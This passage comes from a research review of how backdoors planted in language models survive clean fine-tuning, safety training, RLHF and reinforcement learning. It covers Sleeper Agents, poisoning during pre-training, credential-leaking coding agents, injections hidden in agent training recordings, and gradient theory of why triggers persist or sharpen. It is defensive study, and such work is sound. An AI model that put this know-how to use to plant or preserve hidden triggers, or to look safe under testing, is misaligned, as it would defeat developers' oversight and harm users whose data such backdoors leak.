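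The results for the 30B model need more caution than the others because the attack badly damaged the model. It solved 101 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software problems, before the attack, 20 after the backdoor was planted, and 16 after the developer's clean training. A buyer who ran the benchmark would notice the drop at once. The measured 7% comes from this damaged model, and a 30B model that kept its skills might retain a backdoor better or worse. The two smaller models solved no tasks before the attack and a few afterwards, presumably because the planting data also contained ordinary examples of agent work.

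### Poison that enters during pre-training

A few hundred poisoned documents can plant an attack during pre-training, even though the model continues to see clean data for most of that time. Souly and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They tested whether poisoned documents could teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. For the 13B model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

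The poisoned documents were spread throughout these models' training, so the result doesn't directly measure persistence, but it gives some evidence about forgetting. In the 13B model's training data, poisoned documents were about one billion tokens apart on average. If that much clean text had erased most of what the model learned from each document, the effects could not have added up. Larger models might compensate for some forgetting by learning more from each document. But the team also trained 600M and 2B models on half and twice the usual amount of clean data, and the number of poisoned documents still mattered far more than the amount of clean text between them.

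To test persistence directly, Souly and colleagues resumed training the 6.9B model from the open Pythia family, starting from a published copy saved about halfway through its original training. They taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Three mixtures of clean and poisoned data all brought the attack's success rate close to 100%. The team then continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps of 1,024 passages each, or about 1.7 million passages and 3.6 billion tokens.

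The backdoors' success declined slowly in all three cases, but at different speeds. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so a single early measurement would have ranked them in the wrong order. The team compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about which features make a backdoor last.

In another test, they inserted five batches of poison near the end of Pythia's training, then trained on clean data for the remaining 995 steps. The attack's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. With such a decline, if the rate falls ten percentage points between steps 10 and 100, the next ten-point drop takes another 900 steps. Extrapolating from the early drop would therefore underestimate how much more training is needed.

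Clean training also made the backdoor more selective. Immediately after the poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes made the model switch to German. Early in the clean training, the model mostly stopped responding to these phrases, while the real trigger was still weakening slowly. A tester who knows the trigger only approximately might try similar phrases, see the model rarely switch to German, and wrongly conclude that the backdoor is almost gone.

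Pythia's backdoor at least partly survived training on far more clean passages than the number of examples it took to remove Llama's, so the volume of clean data can't explain the difference. The two tests also differed in model, behaviour, amount of poison and learning rate, and any of these might be responsible. None of these studies put the same backdoor into one copy of a model during pre-training and another during fine-tuning, then gave both copies identical clean training.

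### Training against the unwanted behaviour

Souly and colleagues got much quicker results by training against the unwanted behaviour. They first poisoned two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using 90 and 180 triggered examples out of a total of 10,000. Both versions answered English questions in German when the trigger appeared. They then trained the models on German questions with English answers, without the trigger.

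Training on 50 to 100 of these counterexamples sharply reduced the success rate. After 100, it was below 30% but not zero. The model processed one example per step, so this took at most 100 steps. In a similar test on the poisoned Pythia model, 250 steps with 2,000 counterexamples brought the rate close to zero, whether or not the team had first given Pythia general instruction tuning.

The contrast with the 100,000 harmless examples used on Llama is large, but the models and behaviours were different. Souly and colleagues add that OpenAI's service very likely trains only a small part of the model, as LoRA does, so the backdoor may have been unusually easy to disable. It is also unclear what the model learned from the new training. A model trained to answer German questions in English may have learned never to answer in German, which would stop the backdoor without removing the association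 between the trigger and German. That fix would be unacceptable to a company with German customers.

To make counterexamples of this type, the company needs to know the unwanted behaviour but not necessarily the trigger. For the poisoned film classifier, the closest equivalent would be negative reviews labelled "negative" under ordinary instructions. These might teach it little, because it already gets nearly all of them right. Only reviews with wording Q would contradict the rule directly, and the company may not know Q.

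### An attack that needs the victim's data

In one study, more fine-tuning on clean data made a backdoor more successful. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical malicious company that publishes a model and later wants to steal the private data a customer fine-tunes it on. Before release, the company trains the model to recite user requests from its training data when given a secret instruction. The customer then fine-tunes the model on its own examples, none of which involves that instruction.

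The researchers used 5,000 general requests as the customer's data and trained for five passes, or about 520 steps. They scored an answer by how much of its beginning matched a real request from the customer's data. The average match was 29.8% for Qwen2.5-7B with the backdoor, compared with 13.4% for a model without it. Scores generally rose as the researchers increased the number of passes from one to ten, with smaller gains after the seventh or eighth.

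In this attack the model has to reproduce the customer's own data, which it can do more accurately after more training on that data, so the increase doesn't show that clean data strengthens backdoors in general. By default, Zhang and colleagues' software trained the model to predict the customer's requests as well as the responses. When they excluded the requests from the loss, the average match dropped from 29.8% to 5.2%, confirming how much this training matters. Because the attack targets the customer's data, it can't be scored before the customer has supplied any, and persistence in the usual sense doesn't apply to it.

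The secret instruction did still work after fine-tuning, and a smaller experiment in the same paper measured persistence in a more conventional way. The researchers added about 50 examples that taught the model to give a meaningless fixed answer to a meaningless fixed prompt, so that the company could later recognise copies of its model. After the customer's fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B still gave that answer 99% of the time and Llama 3.1-8B 81% of the time. An unpoisoned model would practically never give it. This persistence is high, but the fine-tuning was mild, with about a sixth of the steps and a fifth of the learning rate that Zhan and colleagues used.

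### Why the results differ

The table sets out the main designs. It gives attack success rates except where it says otherwise.

| Experiment | New data | Steps | Learning rate | Model size | When the poison entered | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | A different classification task | Three passes over 3,257–7,703 examples | 0.00005 | Not stated | Instruction tuning | Target label where another label was correct | 79–100% persistence |
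| Cui and colleagues | Film reviews, then code and mathematics with more reviews | Not given in the main paper | Not given in the main paper | 0.5–1.5 billion | Before release, by fine-tuning or editing weights | A fixed refusal | 0–100% persistence after the first round |
| Souly and colleagues, Llama | Harmless instructions | About 3,100 | 0.00005 | 8 billion | Start of the same fine-tuning run | Complying with a harmful request | Near zero |
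| Zhan and colleagues | Successful runs by coding agents | 3,000 | 0.00005 | 3, 7 and 30 billion | Fine-tuning before release | The correct upload command | 8%, 20% and 7% |
| Souly and colleagues, Pythia | Pre-training text | 995, or at least 1,700 | Based on the original run | 6.9 billion | Pre-training | Switching to German | Slow decline |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | German questions with English answers | 50–100 | Actual rate not public | Not public | Earlier fine-tuning | Switching to German | Below 30% after 100 steps |
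| Zhang and colleagues | General requests | About 520 | 0.00001 | 3–32 billion | Before release | Match with the new training data | Rises with more passes |

The amount of training probably explains part of the disagreement. With common training methods, one step moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate, so the learning rate times the number of steps is a crude limit on how far a weight can move. By that measure, the weights in the agent models of Zhan and colleagues could move about 29 times as far as those in the models of Zhang and colleagues, so it is not surprising that a fixed answer survived the milder training. But the amount of training can't explain all of the disagreement. Souly and colleagues found that poison was mostly ineffective after training on 10,000 examples, while the models of Xu and colleagues were trained on at least about that many at the same learning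 rate and kept most of their backdoors.

The length of the output that an attack requires is another likely cause. The attack that Xu and colleagues studied requires only a short label, whereas Zhan and colleagues' agents had to write a whole command without a mistake. Suppose clean training damages two backdoors equally, so that the model produces each token of the attacker's output correctly 92% of the time. A one-token label would still succeed in 92% of tests, but a 20-token command would succeed in only 19% (0.92²⁰). Real errors aren't independent, and a model that abandons the attack may do so at the first token. Still, part of the contrast between 79% and 8% could come from the scoring alone. Researchers could check this by recording the probability of the attacker's first few tokens as well as complete successes.

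The content of the new data also matters, though the studies don't agree on how. Counterexamples worked fastest, and fresh agent runs had more effect than repeated ones. Training on clean film reviews removed some backdoors in Cui and colleagues' first round of experiments but seems to have protected another in the second.

The experiments show little sign that model size has a simple effect on retention. In the main experiment of Zhan and colleagues, the middle-sized model kept the most of its backdoor, and in their earlier version the 3B model kept more than the 7B. The rare-word trigger of Cui and colleagues survived best in the smallest model, while edited weights survived best in the larger two. Some of the transfer experiments suggested that larger models may learn backdoors more readily, but a company can't tell from this whether they will also retain them for longer.

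Only Xu and colleagues tested an instruction attack, which is the most important gap for anyone dealing with one. The other attacks taught the model new responses. An instruction attack may be unusually durable because it pairs a long trigger with a short, ordinary answer, or it may not have been tested with enough further training. To find out, researchers could train a classifier poisoned with Q on varied, unfamiliar instructions for several thousand steps, testing it at regular intervals alongside an unpoisoned copy. They could then repeat the run with a second model whose backdoor produces a long response to the same trigger.

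Even if Q stopped working in such a test, it might start working again later, as the partial recovery of the tuned trigger in Qwen2.5-1.5B suggests. A company that keeps training its model should therefore repeat the test after every later round, including rounds unrelated to film reviews.

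## Experiments on safety training, preference training and reinforcement learning

Ordinary fine-tuning sometimes weakens a backdoor, but only by accident. Developers also train models specifically to behave well, and the best-known experiment on this kind of training found that it worked no better against backdoors. Attempts to repeat the supervised part of that experiment have had mixed results. The few tests of reinforcement learning on agents have found that it leaves backdoors roughly as strong as before.

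### The Sleeper Agents experiment

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained versions of Anthropic's Claude to misbehave only when a trigger was present. One kind of model repeated a hostile sentence when a tag marked the prompt as coming from deployment. Another wrote code with security flaws. The attack supplied the bad responses as well as the triggers, so it was not an instruction attack.

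The team then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised training on helpful, honest and harmless answers; reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers; and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and then penalises the misbehaviour. None of them removed the backdoors, according to the summary in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication.

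The result depended on model size. *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming*, a research note on a related experiment, reports that models with fewer than 52 billion weights did not resist reinforcement learning, and that supervised training generally worked better than reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues compared sizes only for reinforcement learning, so their paper can't show whether larger models also resist supervised training better.

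In one configuration, the code-writing model inserted flaws slightly more often after reinforcement learning than before. Zhan and colleagues report that the original team considered both noise and improved ability as explanations. A model that gets better at writing code may also get better at writing the flawed code that its backdoor triggers.

### How training on failures can sharpen a trigger

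Adversarial training sometimes left the bad behaviour in place and made it harder to detect. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes cases in which it taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so that they appeared safe when tested.

The film classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose the company's testers never find wording Q but do find R, a similar wording that also makes the model call bad reviews "positive". In a crude picture of the backdoor, an instruction scores 2 points for the words that Q and R share and another 2 for the words found only in Q. The model gives the attacker's answer when the total exceeds 1. Q scores 4 and R scores 2, so both set off the backdoor.

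The company now trains the model on negative reviews with R and the correct label. This lowers the value of the shared words, say from 2 to 0.5. R then stops working, and the loss on these examples is close to zero. The words unique to Q never appeared in this training, so their slope was zero and they are still worth 2 points. Q therefore scores 2.5 and works as well as before. If the testers then try more wordings like R, they will find nothing wrong.

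Training could instead lower the model's general tendency to give the attacker's answer, which would weaken Q too. *Political sycophancy* tested which of these happens in a small model, Gemma-3-4B. The researchers first trained it to give conservative answers to conservative users and liberal answers to liberal ones, so the trigger was the user's politics. They then trained it to give liberal answers to users who were only subtly conservative. These users' profiles mentioned that they liked guns, but many of them could have been liberals.

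After training on 16 such examples, repeated many times, the model gave liberal answers to plainly conservative users 85% of the time. With 800 examples, it did so 99% of the time. Training on near misses had therefore weakened the true trigger, the opposite of what the Sleeper Agents result would suggest.

The kind of trigger may explain the difference. A plainly conservative user differs from a subtly conservative one mainly in degree, so the model has no equivalent of the words found only in Q to rely on. The repair also made the model answer liberal and conservative users almost identically, and its answers to liberal users became less liberal. The researchers note that a developer would normally mix in ordinary examples to prevent such side effects, and that this might teach the model to distinguish the two groups again.

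### Attempts to replicate the result

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* comes closest to the original set-up. The researchers planted the hostile-sentence backdoor in Llama models with 70 and 8 billion weights, and every model began with an attack success rate of 100%. They then trained the models on ordinary requests, using either normal helpful answers or pirate-style answers, which were harmless but very unlike the models' usual ones.

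The five versions differed in how the researchers planted the backdoor. For some, the normal answers in the planting data came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the researchers then deleted the reasoning. They also used two optimisers, Adam and SOAP, which calculate weight updates from gradients in different ways.

| Model | Scratchpad used for planting data? | Optimiser | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
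|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

Supervised training on good answers failed to remove the backdoor in four of the five versions, which supports the original finding, but the details differed. Hubinger and colleagues found that scratchpad data made a backdoor more durable, while here it made the backdoor easier to remove. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in one of the small models, and it survived even when all the weights were trained at an unacceptably high learning rate.

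"Gone" in the last column means only that the model stopped producing the hostile sentence. When the researchers trained pirate-speaking models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, even when the pirate training had changed all the weights and the later training changed only a LoRA adapter. So the pirate training had suppressed the association without removing it, and a customer who disliked the style could have unknowingly restored the backdoor by training the model to talk normally.

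Some backdoors also disappeared early in training on normal answers and returned later in the same run, which the researchers could neither predict nor explain. This closely resembles the partial recovery that Cui and colleagues saw in one of their Qwen models.

The learning rate had a large effect in both replications. For the 70B models, pirate training at a rate of 0.0003 removed the behaviour in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps. A few large steps therefore did more than many small ones with a greater combined size, so multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps does not fully capture the effect of training.

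*Political sycophancy* found the same pattern when its researchers trained Gemma only on liberal users, with no examples of the trigger. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the share of conservative answers to conservative users fell by 88.5 percentage points in one model and 57.7 points in a second, built the same way from a different random seed. At a tenth of that rate, it fell by 5 points. The higher rate did not lower the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The Llama repairs, however, caused a loss of ability that the researchers describe as fairly substantial, though they expect that further training could restore most of it.

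Another replication, also titled *Sleeper Agents* (2026), found that the backdoor could be removed from small models and that size made little difference within the range it tested. The 8B Llama whose backdoor was hard to remove shows that this isn't a general rule. Neither of the two larger replications used reinforcement learning, so they can't confirm or refute the part of the original experiment in which size mattered.

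### Poison in pre-training, then safety training

Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning finished models on a lot of malicious data. An outsider who can only put text on the web has much less control. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested that situation by training models with 600 million to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them from poisoned documents. The team then applied supervised training for helpfulness and safety, followed by DPO on the same datasets.

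They tried four attacks. Three used triggers meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat the private contents of its prompt, or comply with a harmful request. The fourth had no trigger and was meant to change the model's beliefs, such as which of two products was better.

All the attacks except the harmful-request one persisted, meaning that the poisoned models still differed measurably from unpoisoned ones after DPO. This is a lower standard than measuring how much of the original success rate remained, which the team could not do for most attacks because a model fresh from pre-training doesn't yet behave like a chatbot. The belief-changing attack had no trigger, so it doesn't count as a backdoor, and two of the other three attacks survived.

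The gibberish attack was by far the strongest. Poisoned models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger, and without the trigger their text was as fluent as that of clean models. The prompt-stealing attack extracted more text from poisoned models than a handwritten extraction prompt did from clean ones, except at the smallest model size, where it extracted slightly less.

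Poisoned models were no more likely to give unsafe answers when the trigger followed a harmful request, but they often produced incoherent text, which unpoisoned models did not do. Some link between the trigger and unusual behaviour had evidently survived. The team suggests that its models, trained on only about 5% of the usual data, may not have been capable enough to give a coherent harmful answer. If so, the attack's failure may not be due to safety training.

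The data could be another reason. The safety examples included harmful requests with safe answers, which are close to counterexamples to this attack even though they lack the trigger. Ordinary helpful conversations contain nothing that comes as close to contradicting a rule about gibberish.

In a further experiment, Zhang, Rando and colleagues reduced the amount of poison for the gibberish attack. The attack still clearly persisted when 0.001% of the tokens, about a million, were poisoned, and 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%. Every model was trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the experiment can't show whether the percentage or the absolute amount of poison matters. Later work by Souly and colleagues suggests that it is the absolute amount.

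### Whether RLHF mitigates instruction attacks

Of the teams discussed here, only Xu and colleagues combined RLHF with an actual instruction attack. They conclude that RLHF might mitigate such backdoors to some degree. In their experiment, RLHF came before the poisoning, so the result doesn't show that a company can use RLHF to repair a model that is already poisoned.

Researchers poisoned two versions of the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2, the base model and the chat model that Meta had already trained with RLHF. The chat model was harder to poison on all three tasks tested. The attack success rate on film reviews was 96.5% in the base model and 76.3% in the chat model. It was 84.4% and 72.2% on emotion in tweets, and 83.3% and 45.6% on hate speech. The researchers did not test whether applying RLHF to a model that already has the backdoor would remove it.

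The two questions can have different answers. An RLHF-trained model might resist a new rule because it already has strong habits about how to answer, and a backdoor planted earlier could be one of those habits. Meta also fine-tuned the chat model on example conversations in addition to using RLHF, so comparing it with the base model can't show which part of the training made the difference.

The 45.6% rate on hate speech could mean that the poisoning mostly failed, if ordinary errors account for about 35% on that task, as they probably do in the team's FLAN-T5 models. The 76.3% rate on film reviews is harder to attribute to ordinary errors, and a company would be unlikely to call a model with that rate safe.

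To test whether RLHF can remove an attack, researchers would have to poison a base model, apply RLHF to it, and measure how well the attack works before and after. They would also need a poisoned copy that had received the same amount of supervised training instead of RLHF.

### Reinforcement learning on agents

Zhan and colleagues measured a backdoor before and after reinforcement learning, though for a different kind of attack. Clean supervised training had left the credential-stealing backdoor in their coding agents with success rates of 7% to 20%. The agents then went through 150 steps of reinforcement learning on 1,600 software tasks. An agent earned full reward for solving a task, partial reward for a patch that resembled the correct one, and nothing if it produced no patch.

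Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, ran a similar test on an agent that handles customer requests by calling software tools. The agent had learned to send users' details to an attacker's server when a trigger appeared. The researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to the poisoned model, making three passes over 200 clean retail tasks and rewarding only task completion.

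| Experiment | Where the trigger appears | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, 3B | Random point in the run | 8% | 7% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 7B | Random point in the run | 20% | 20% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 30B | Random point in the run | 7% | 8% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 3B | Earliest possible point | 0% | 0% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 7B | Earliest possible point | 2% | 2% |
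| Zhan and colleagues, 30B | Earliest possible point | 6% | 12% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, 7B | During a retail task | 99.7% | 99.6% |

The rise from 6% to 12% could be due to chance, because each figure comes from only 100 test inputs. If the true rate was the same both times, the best estimate of it is 9%, and the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.09 × 0.91 / 100), or about 4 percentage points. The rise is roughly 1.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 14% of the time.

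That calculation treats the two sets of inputs as independent, but Zhan and colleagues used the same 100 inputs before and after. A paired test uses only the inputs whose outcome changed. If the original six attacks all still succeeded and six others did too, the probability of a result at least this uneven by chance is about 3% (2 × 0.5⁶). If one of the original six failed and seven others succeeded, the probability is 7%. Zhan and colleagues also made 12 such comparisons, including six on models with a strengthened backdoor, and this one had the largest relative rise. Across all 12, the number of successful attacks rose from 244 to 259 out of 1,200. The evidence doesn't establish that reinforcement learning strengthened the backdoor, and Zhan and colleagues say that whether the increases would recur is unresolved.

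The tests were also too small to show that reinforcement learning had no effect on the attack. Two independent measurements of 20% are compatible with a true change of about 11 points in either direction, so the training could have removed a fair part of what remained in the 7B model. The training also hardly changed the agents' ordinary performance, which makes this a weak test of whether the attack survives reinforcement learning. The 7B agent solved 20 of 300 benchmark tasks before training and 27 after, the 3B agent solved the same number both times, and the 30B agent did slightly worse.

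Boisvert and colleagues provide better evidence that a backdoor can survive reinforcement learning. Their agent clearly learned from the training, completing 35.4% of tasks before it and 45.3% after, but the backdoor still worked almost perfectly.

They also tested clean supervised training, and their results differ from those of Zhan and colleagues, who found that backdoors lost most of their strength in supervised training. After up to 5,000 clean examples, the attack's success rate in the tool-using agents was still above 90%. In agents that browse websites it was 100%, even though the clean data came from the same collection that the attack had poisoned.

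Part of the reason may be that Boisvert and colleagues heavily poisoned the models they used for this test, at rates of 50% for the tool-using agents and 25% for the web agents. They also counted an attack as successful if the agent sent the data at any point in a task, whereas Zhan and colleagues looked only at the agent's next action. With a 20% chance at each of ten independent steps, an agent would leak the data in 89% of tasks. Real steps aren't independent, but counting leaks over several steps will still tend to produce higher success rates.

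*Malice in Agentland* also shows how an attacker could plant such a backdoor without access to the training data. Many developers train agents on recordings of a stronger model. The researchers hid instructions in web pages and tool outputs that the stronger model would read, and the responses that followed them became training examples. The same hidden text worked on 17% of tool-use tasks and 41% of web tasks when used as an ordinary prompt injection. Against agents fine-tuned on the recordings, it worked on 100% and about 92%.

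### Why rewards have little to correct

Reinforcement learning can only reward or penalise what a model does during training. Suppose the company gives its film classifier 10,000 practice reviews, none of them with wording Q, and rewards correct answers. The model never shows the behaviour that Q triggers, so it earns the same reward as it would without the backdoor. Training may still weaken the backdoor as a side effect of changing shared weights, but the model earns no extra reward for this. The usual penalty for straying from the starting model also limits such side effects, because the starting model is the poisoned one.

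Adding the trigger to the practice tasks is not always enough to remove an attack. The agent that leaked customer data could still complete the customer's request, and Boisvert and colleagues point out that rewarding only the outcome does not discourage such a leak. They also built a web agent that, when triggered, interrupted its work to visit an attacker's site, and its task success was only 5%. A reward for finishing the task would penalise that behaviour if the trigger appeared in training.

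A third obstacle appears when the backdoor is very reliable. Both agent studies used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which a model makes several attempts at the same task. Training then makes an attempt more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / spread of rewards in the group

If a classifier answers "positive" in all eight attempts at a negative review containing the trigger, every attempt gets a reward of zero. Each reward then equals the group average, so the advantage is zero, and in practice the software sets the update to zero. The model has to answer correctly at least once in the group before training can make that answer more likely. If the attack succeeds 99.9% of the time, fewer than 1% of groups of eight would contain a correct answer.

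*A Study of Post-Training for Removing Hidden Objectives* (2026) observed this collapse directly. The study trained models to follow a misleading cue in multiple-choice questions, such as a snippet of code that purported to reveal the answer. It then tried to remove the habit with the cue present and the correct answers known. GRPO had no effect on Qwen3-4B. On Llama-3.2-3B, it removed 77% to 87% of the code-cue and metadata-cue habits in the successful runs reported individually. It removed nothing in other runs that differed only in their random seed. In every failed run, no group in the logs had a usable difference in reward. Making the model's choices more random helped in one set-up and failed in others.

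Supervised training on the same questions removed 62% to 94% of the behaviour, depending on the model and the cue. The training data supplies the right answer, so the model doesn't have to find it.

DPO also receives the right answer, yet it failed in eight of nine conditions. It failed because its loss depends on how much the preferred answer has gained on the rejected one, relative to the starting model, and not on which is now more likely. Suppose a model gives the attacker's answer 99.99% of the time and the correct one 0.001%, and training raises the correct answer a thousandfold, to 1%. With DPO's scaling factor set to 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to about 0.001, so further training changes little. The model still gives the attacker's answer about 99% of the time, but a developer who watched only the loss would think that the repair had worked.

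These results are a limited guide to backdoors. The people repairing the models knew exactly what they were removing and had data from the same source as the poison. The largest model, GPT-OSS-20B, followed the cues 88% to 98% of the time before anyone trained it to, so the experiment mostly tested a habit it already had. DPO succeeded only on this model, where it reduced the use of one cue to 31%, but later preference training on ordinary questions brought it back to 90.5%. The researchers also describe the supervised repairs as erasure because the repaired models behaved like clean ones, but the pirate-speaking Llamas show that similar behaviour can't establish this.

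If the company knows Q, supervised training on bad reviews that contain Q is therefore more dependable than training with rewards. If it uses GRPO anyway, it should log how many groups contain different rewards. If none do, the run will finish without an error message and leave the backdoor unchanged.

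## Theory of why clean training can leave a backdoor in place

Clean training weakens a backdoor only if it changes the weights that the backdoor depends on. In the simplest case, it never changes the most important of those weights, and a model with two weights is enough to show why.

### A toy model

The following model is only an illustration. Suppose that the film classifier has just two weights, b and v, and that it calls a negative review "positive" with probability

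P = sigmoid(b + v·t), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is 1 if the instruction contains wording Q and 0 if it doesn't. The weight b sets the ordinary error rate, and v is the backdoor. With b = −3 and v = 8, the model wrongly answers "positive" 4.7% of the time without Q and 99.3% of the time with it.

For this model, the slope of the loss is P − y for b and (P − y)·t for v, where y is 1 if the training label is "positive" and 0 if it is "negative". A clean review has t = 0, so the slope for v is exactly zero, however many clean reviews the company uses. For a single counterexample containing Q, the slope for v is about 0.99.

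Clean training can still weaken the attack through b. The table shows what happens if the company trains on clean negative reviews with a learning rate of 1.

| Clean steps | b | v | "Positive" without Q | "Positive" with Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.0 | 8 | 4.7% | 99.3% |
| 100 | −4.8 | 8 | 0.8% | 96% |
| 1,000 | −6.9 | 8 | 0.1% | 75% |
| 3,000 | −8.0 | 8 | 0.03% | 50% |
| 10,000 | −9.2 | 8 | 0.01% | 23% |

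Three counterexamples would lower the rate with Q to 40%, a larger drop than 3,000 clean reviews would produce. Clean training is slow because the model soon makes almost no mistakes on clean reviews, so it has little left to learn from them. Each further drop in b therefore takes many more steps than the last, much as the backdoor in Pythia faded with the logarithm of the number of clean steps.

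Throughout the table, v stays at 8. If later training raised b back to −3, Q would work 99.3% of the time, as it did before the attempted repair. Something similar may have happened inside the pirate-speaking Llama models, whose backdoor returned when researchers taught them to talk normally. The table also makes the repair look more effective than it would be in practice, because its figures are based on data in which "positive" is always the wrong answer. Real clean data includes positive reviews, which push b up.

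Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg described the zero-slope problem in image-recognition networks in *Fine-Pruning* (2018). They explain that clean data does not activate the neurons that carry a backdoor, so their gradients are close to zero and fine-tuning hardly changes them. In mathematical terms, the direction v lies in a null space, a set of changes to the weights that do not affect the loss on the current data. Huang, Chen and Dong note in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) that in linear models, fine-tuning can preserve the part of the earlier solution that lies in the new task's null space. That part does not affect the loss on the new task, but it may help the model relearn its old behaviour quickly.

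*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor if the loss is strongly convex, which means roughly that it forms a bowl with a single lowest point. Training then ends up at that point wherever it began. The theorem doesn't apply to the toy model, because its clean loss is a trough, perfectly flat along v, and so has no single lowest point.

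Weight decay, a common training option that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would turn the trough into a bowl, but removing the backdoor could still take a great deal of fine-tuning. With a decay setting of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.00005, v would fall from 8 to only 7.988 in 3,000 steps, and halving it would take about 1.4 million steps.

### Shared weights

Clean training erodes backdoors much faster and less predictably in experiments than in the toy model. The main difference is that a language model has no weight reserved for Q. It recognises Q and produces the attacker's answer using weights that also process other instructions and produce ordinary answers. Clean training changes these shared weights to fit the clean data, and this damages the backdoor as a side effect.

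Suppose an ordinary instruction in the toy model shares some words with Q, so that t is 0.1 instead of 0. The slope for v on a clean negative review is then about 0.01 instead of zero. That is a hundredth of the slope from a counterexample, but thousands of clean examples could gradually shrink v.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence for this sharing. It found that training an unrelated backdoor into a model erased about 56% of the existing ones.

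Sharing weights with the clean task can also protect a backdoor. If the clean task depends on a certain weight staying large, and the backdoor uses the same weight, training on clean data will preserve the backdoor too. So to predict whether a particular backdoor will fade, one has to know both that weights are shared and in which direction the clean data pushes them.

### The effect of one clean step

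Zhan and colleagues derive a formula for that direction. Let the backdoor loss be low when the model is likely to give the attacker's output after the trigger. Write G_clean for the list of slopes of the clean loss, one for each weight, and G_backdoor for the corresponding slopes of the backdoor loss. One clean training step with learning rate η changes the weights by

−η · G_clean

For a small change in the weights, the change in any loss is approximately the sum, over all weights, of the slope times the amount that weight moved. Applied to the backdoor loss, this gives

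change in backdoor loss ≈ −η · (G_backdoor · G_clean)

The dot stands for the inner product, which is found by multiplying the two slopes for each weight and adding up the results. If the inner product is positive, the clean step lowers the backdoor loss and strengthens the backdoor. If it is negative, the step weakens the backdoor, and if it is zero, the step leaves the backdoor unchanged to first order.

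In the toy model, the loss on a clean negative review has slopes of 0.047 for b and 0 for v, while the backdoor loss has a slope of −0.0067 for each. The inner product is 0.047 × (−0.0067) + 0 × (−0.0067), or about −0.0003, so a clean step with a learning rate of 1 raises the backdoor loss by about 0.0003. The loss on a counterexample has slopes of 0.99 for both weights, so the same step on it raises the backdoor loss by 0.013, about 42 times as much.

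The formula is only an approximation. In this tiny model, the counterexample raises the backdoor loss by 0.041, three times the predicted amount, because the slopes change during the step. Zhan and colleagues therefore say that their result cannot predict the whole course of training or the effects of reinforcement learning. Most training software also rescales the slopes before applying them, so even the first step of real training may not point in the direction the formula assumes.

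### Strength and compatibility

Zhan and colleagues use the formula to define two properties of a poisoned model. *Backdoor strength* is the negative logarithm of the backdoor loss (plus a tiny constant for numerical stability). *Gradient compatibility* is the inner product of the clean and backdoor gradients divided by the length of the backdoor gradient, which measures how far the clean gradient points along the backdoor gradient. Clean training initially reinforces the backdoor if compatibility is positive and erodes it if compatibility is negative.

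Strength can distinguish between poisoned models that have the same measured attack success rate. If one model gives the attacker's output with a probability of 99.998% and another with a probability of 99.9999%, both would score 100% on any test of ordinary size, but their strengths are about 10.8 and 13.8.

In the toy model, strength comes to 5.0, the same as b + v. They match because, when the attacker's output is nearly certain, strength is almost equal to that output's log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the model will produce it. Clean training has to reduce those log-odds to about zero before the attack's success rate falls to half.

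This also explains why the success rate can stay high for a long time and then fall quickly. Huang, Chen and Dong's general formula for how training changes a behaviour includes the probability of the behaviour multiplied by the probability of its absence. This product is 0.25 when the behaviour occurs half the time but only 0.0066 when it occurs 99.3% of the time. The same small change in log-odds therefore changes the success rate about 38 times as much at 50% as at 99.3%.

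To test whether strength matters in practice, Zhan and colleagues made variants of one poisoned model that differed in strength but all had compatibility close to zero. They then gave each variant the same clean training. Afterwards, the weakest variants had an attack success rate of 23%, and the strongest had up to 95%. When they held strength nearly constant and varied compatibility, the success rate after training also generally rose with compatibility, although not at every point.

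These results support the theory but come from favourable conditions. The researchers could not vary the two properties fully independently. They calculated compatibility from the same clean data they then used for training. A company inspecting a downloaded model could also do this, but an attacker usually could not. The experiment also used their earlier, less strict data split.

The measurements from Zhan and colleagues' main experiment for the three ordinary backdoors before clean training offer a rough check. They calculated compatibility here from clean data separate from the developer's.

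| Model | Strength | Compatibility | Attack success after clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 9.5 | −0.121 | 8% |
| 7B | 10.9 | −0.079 | 20% |
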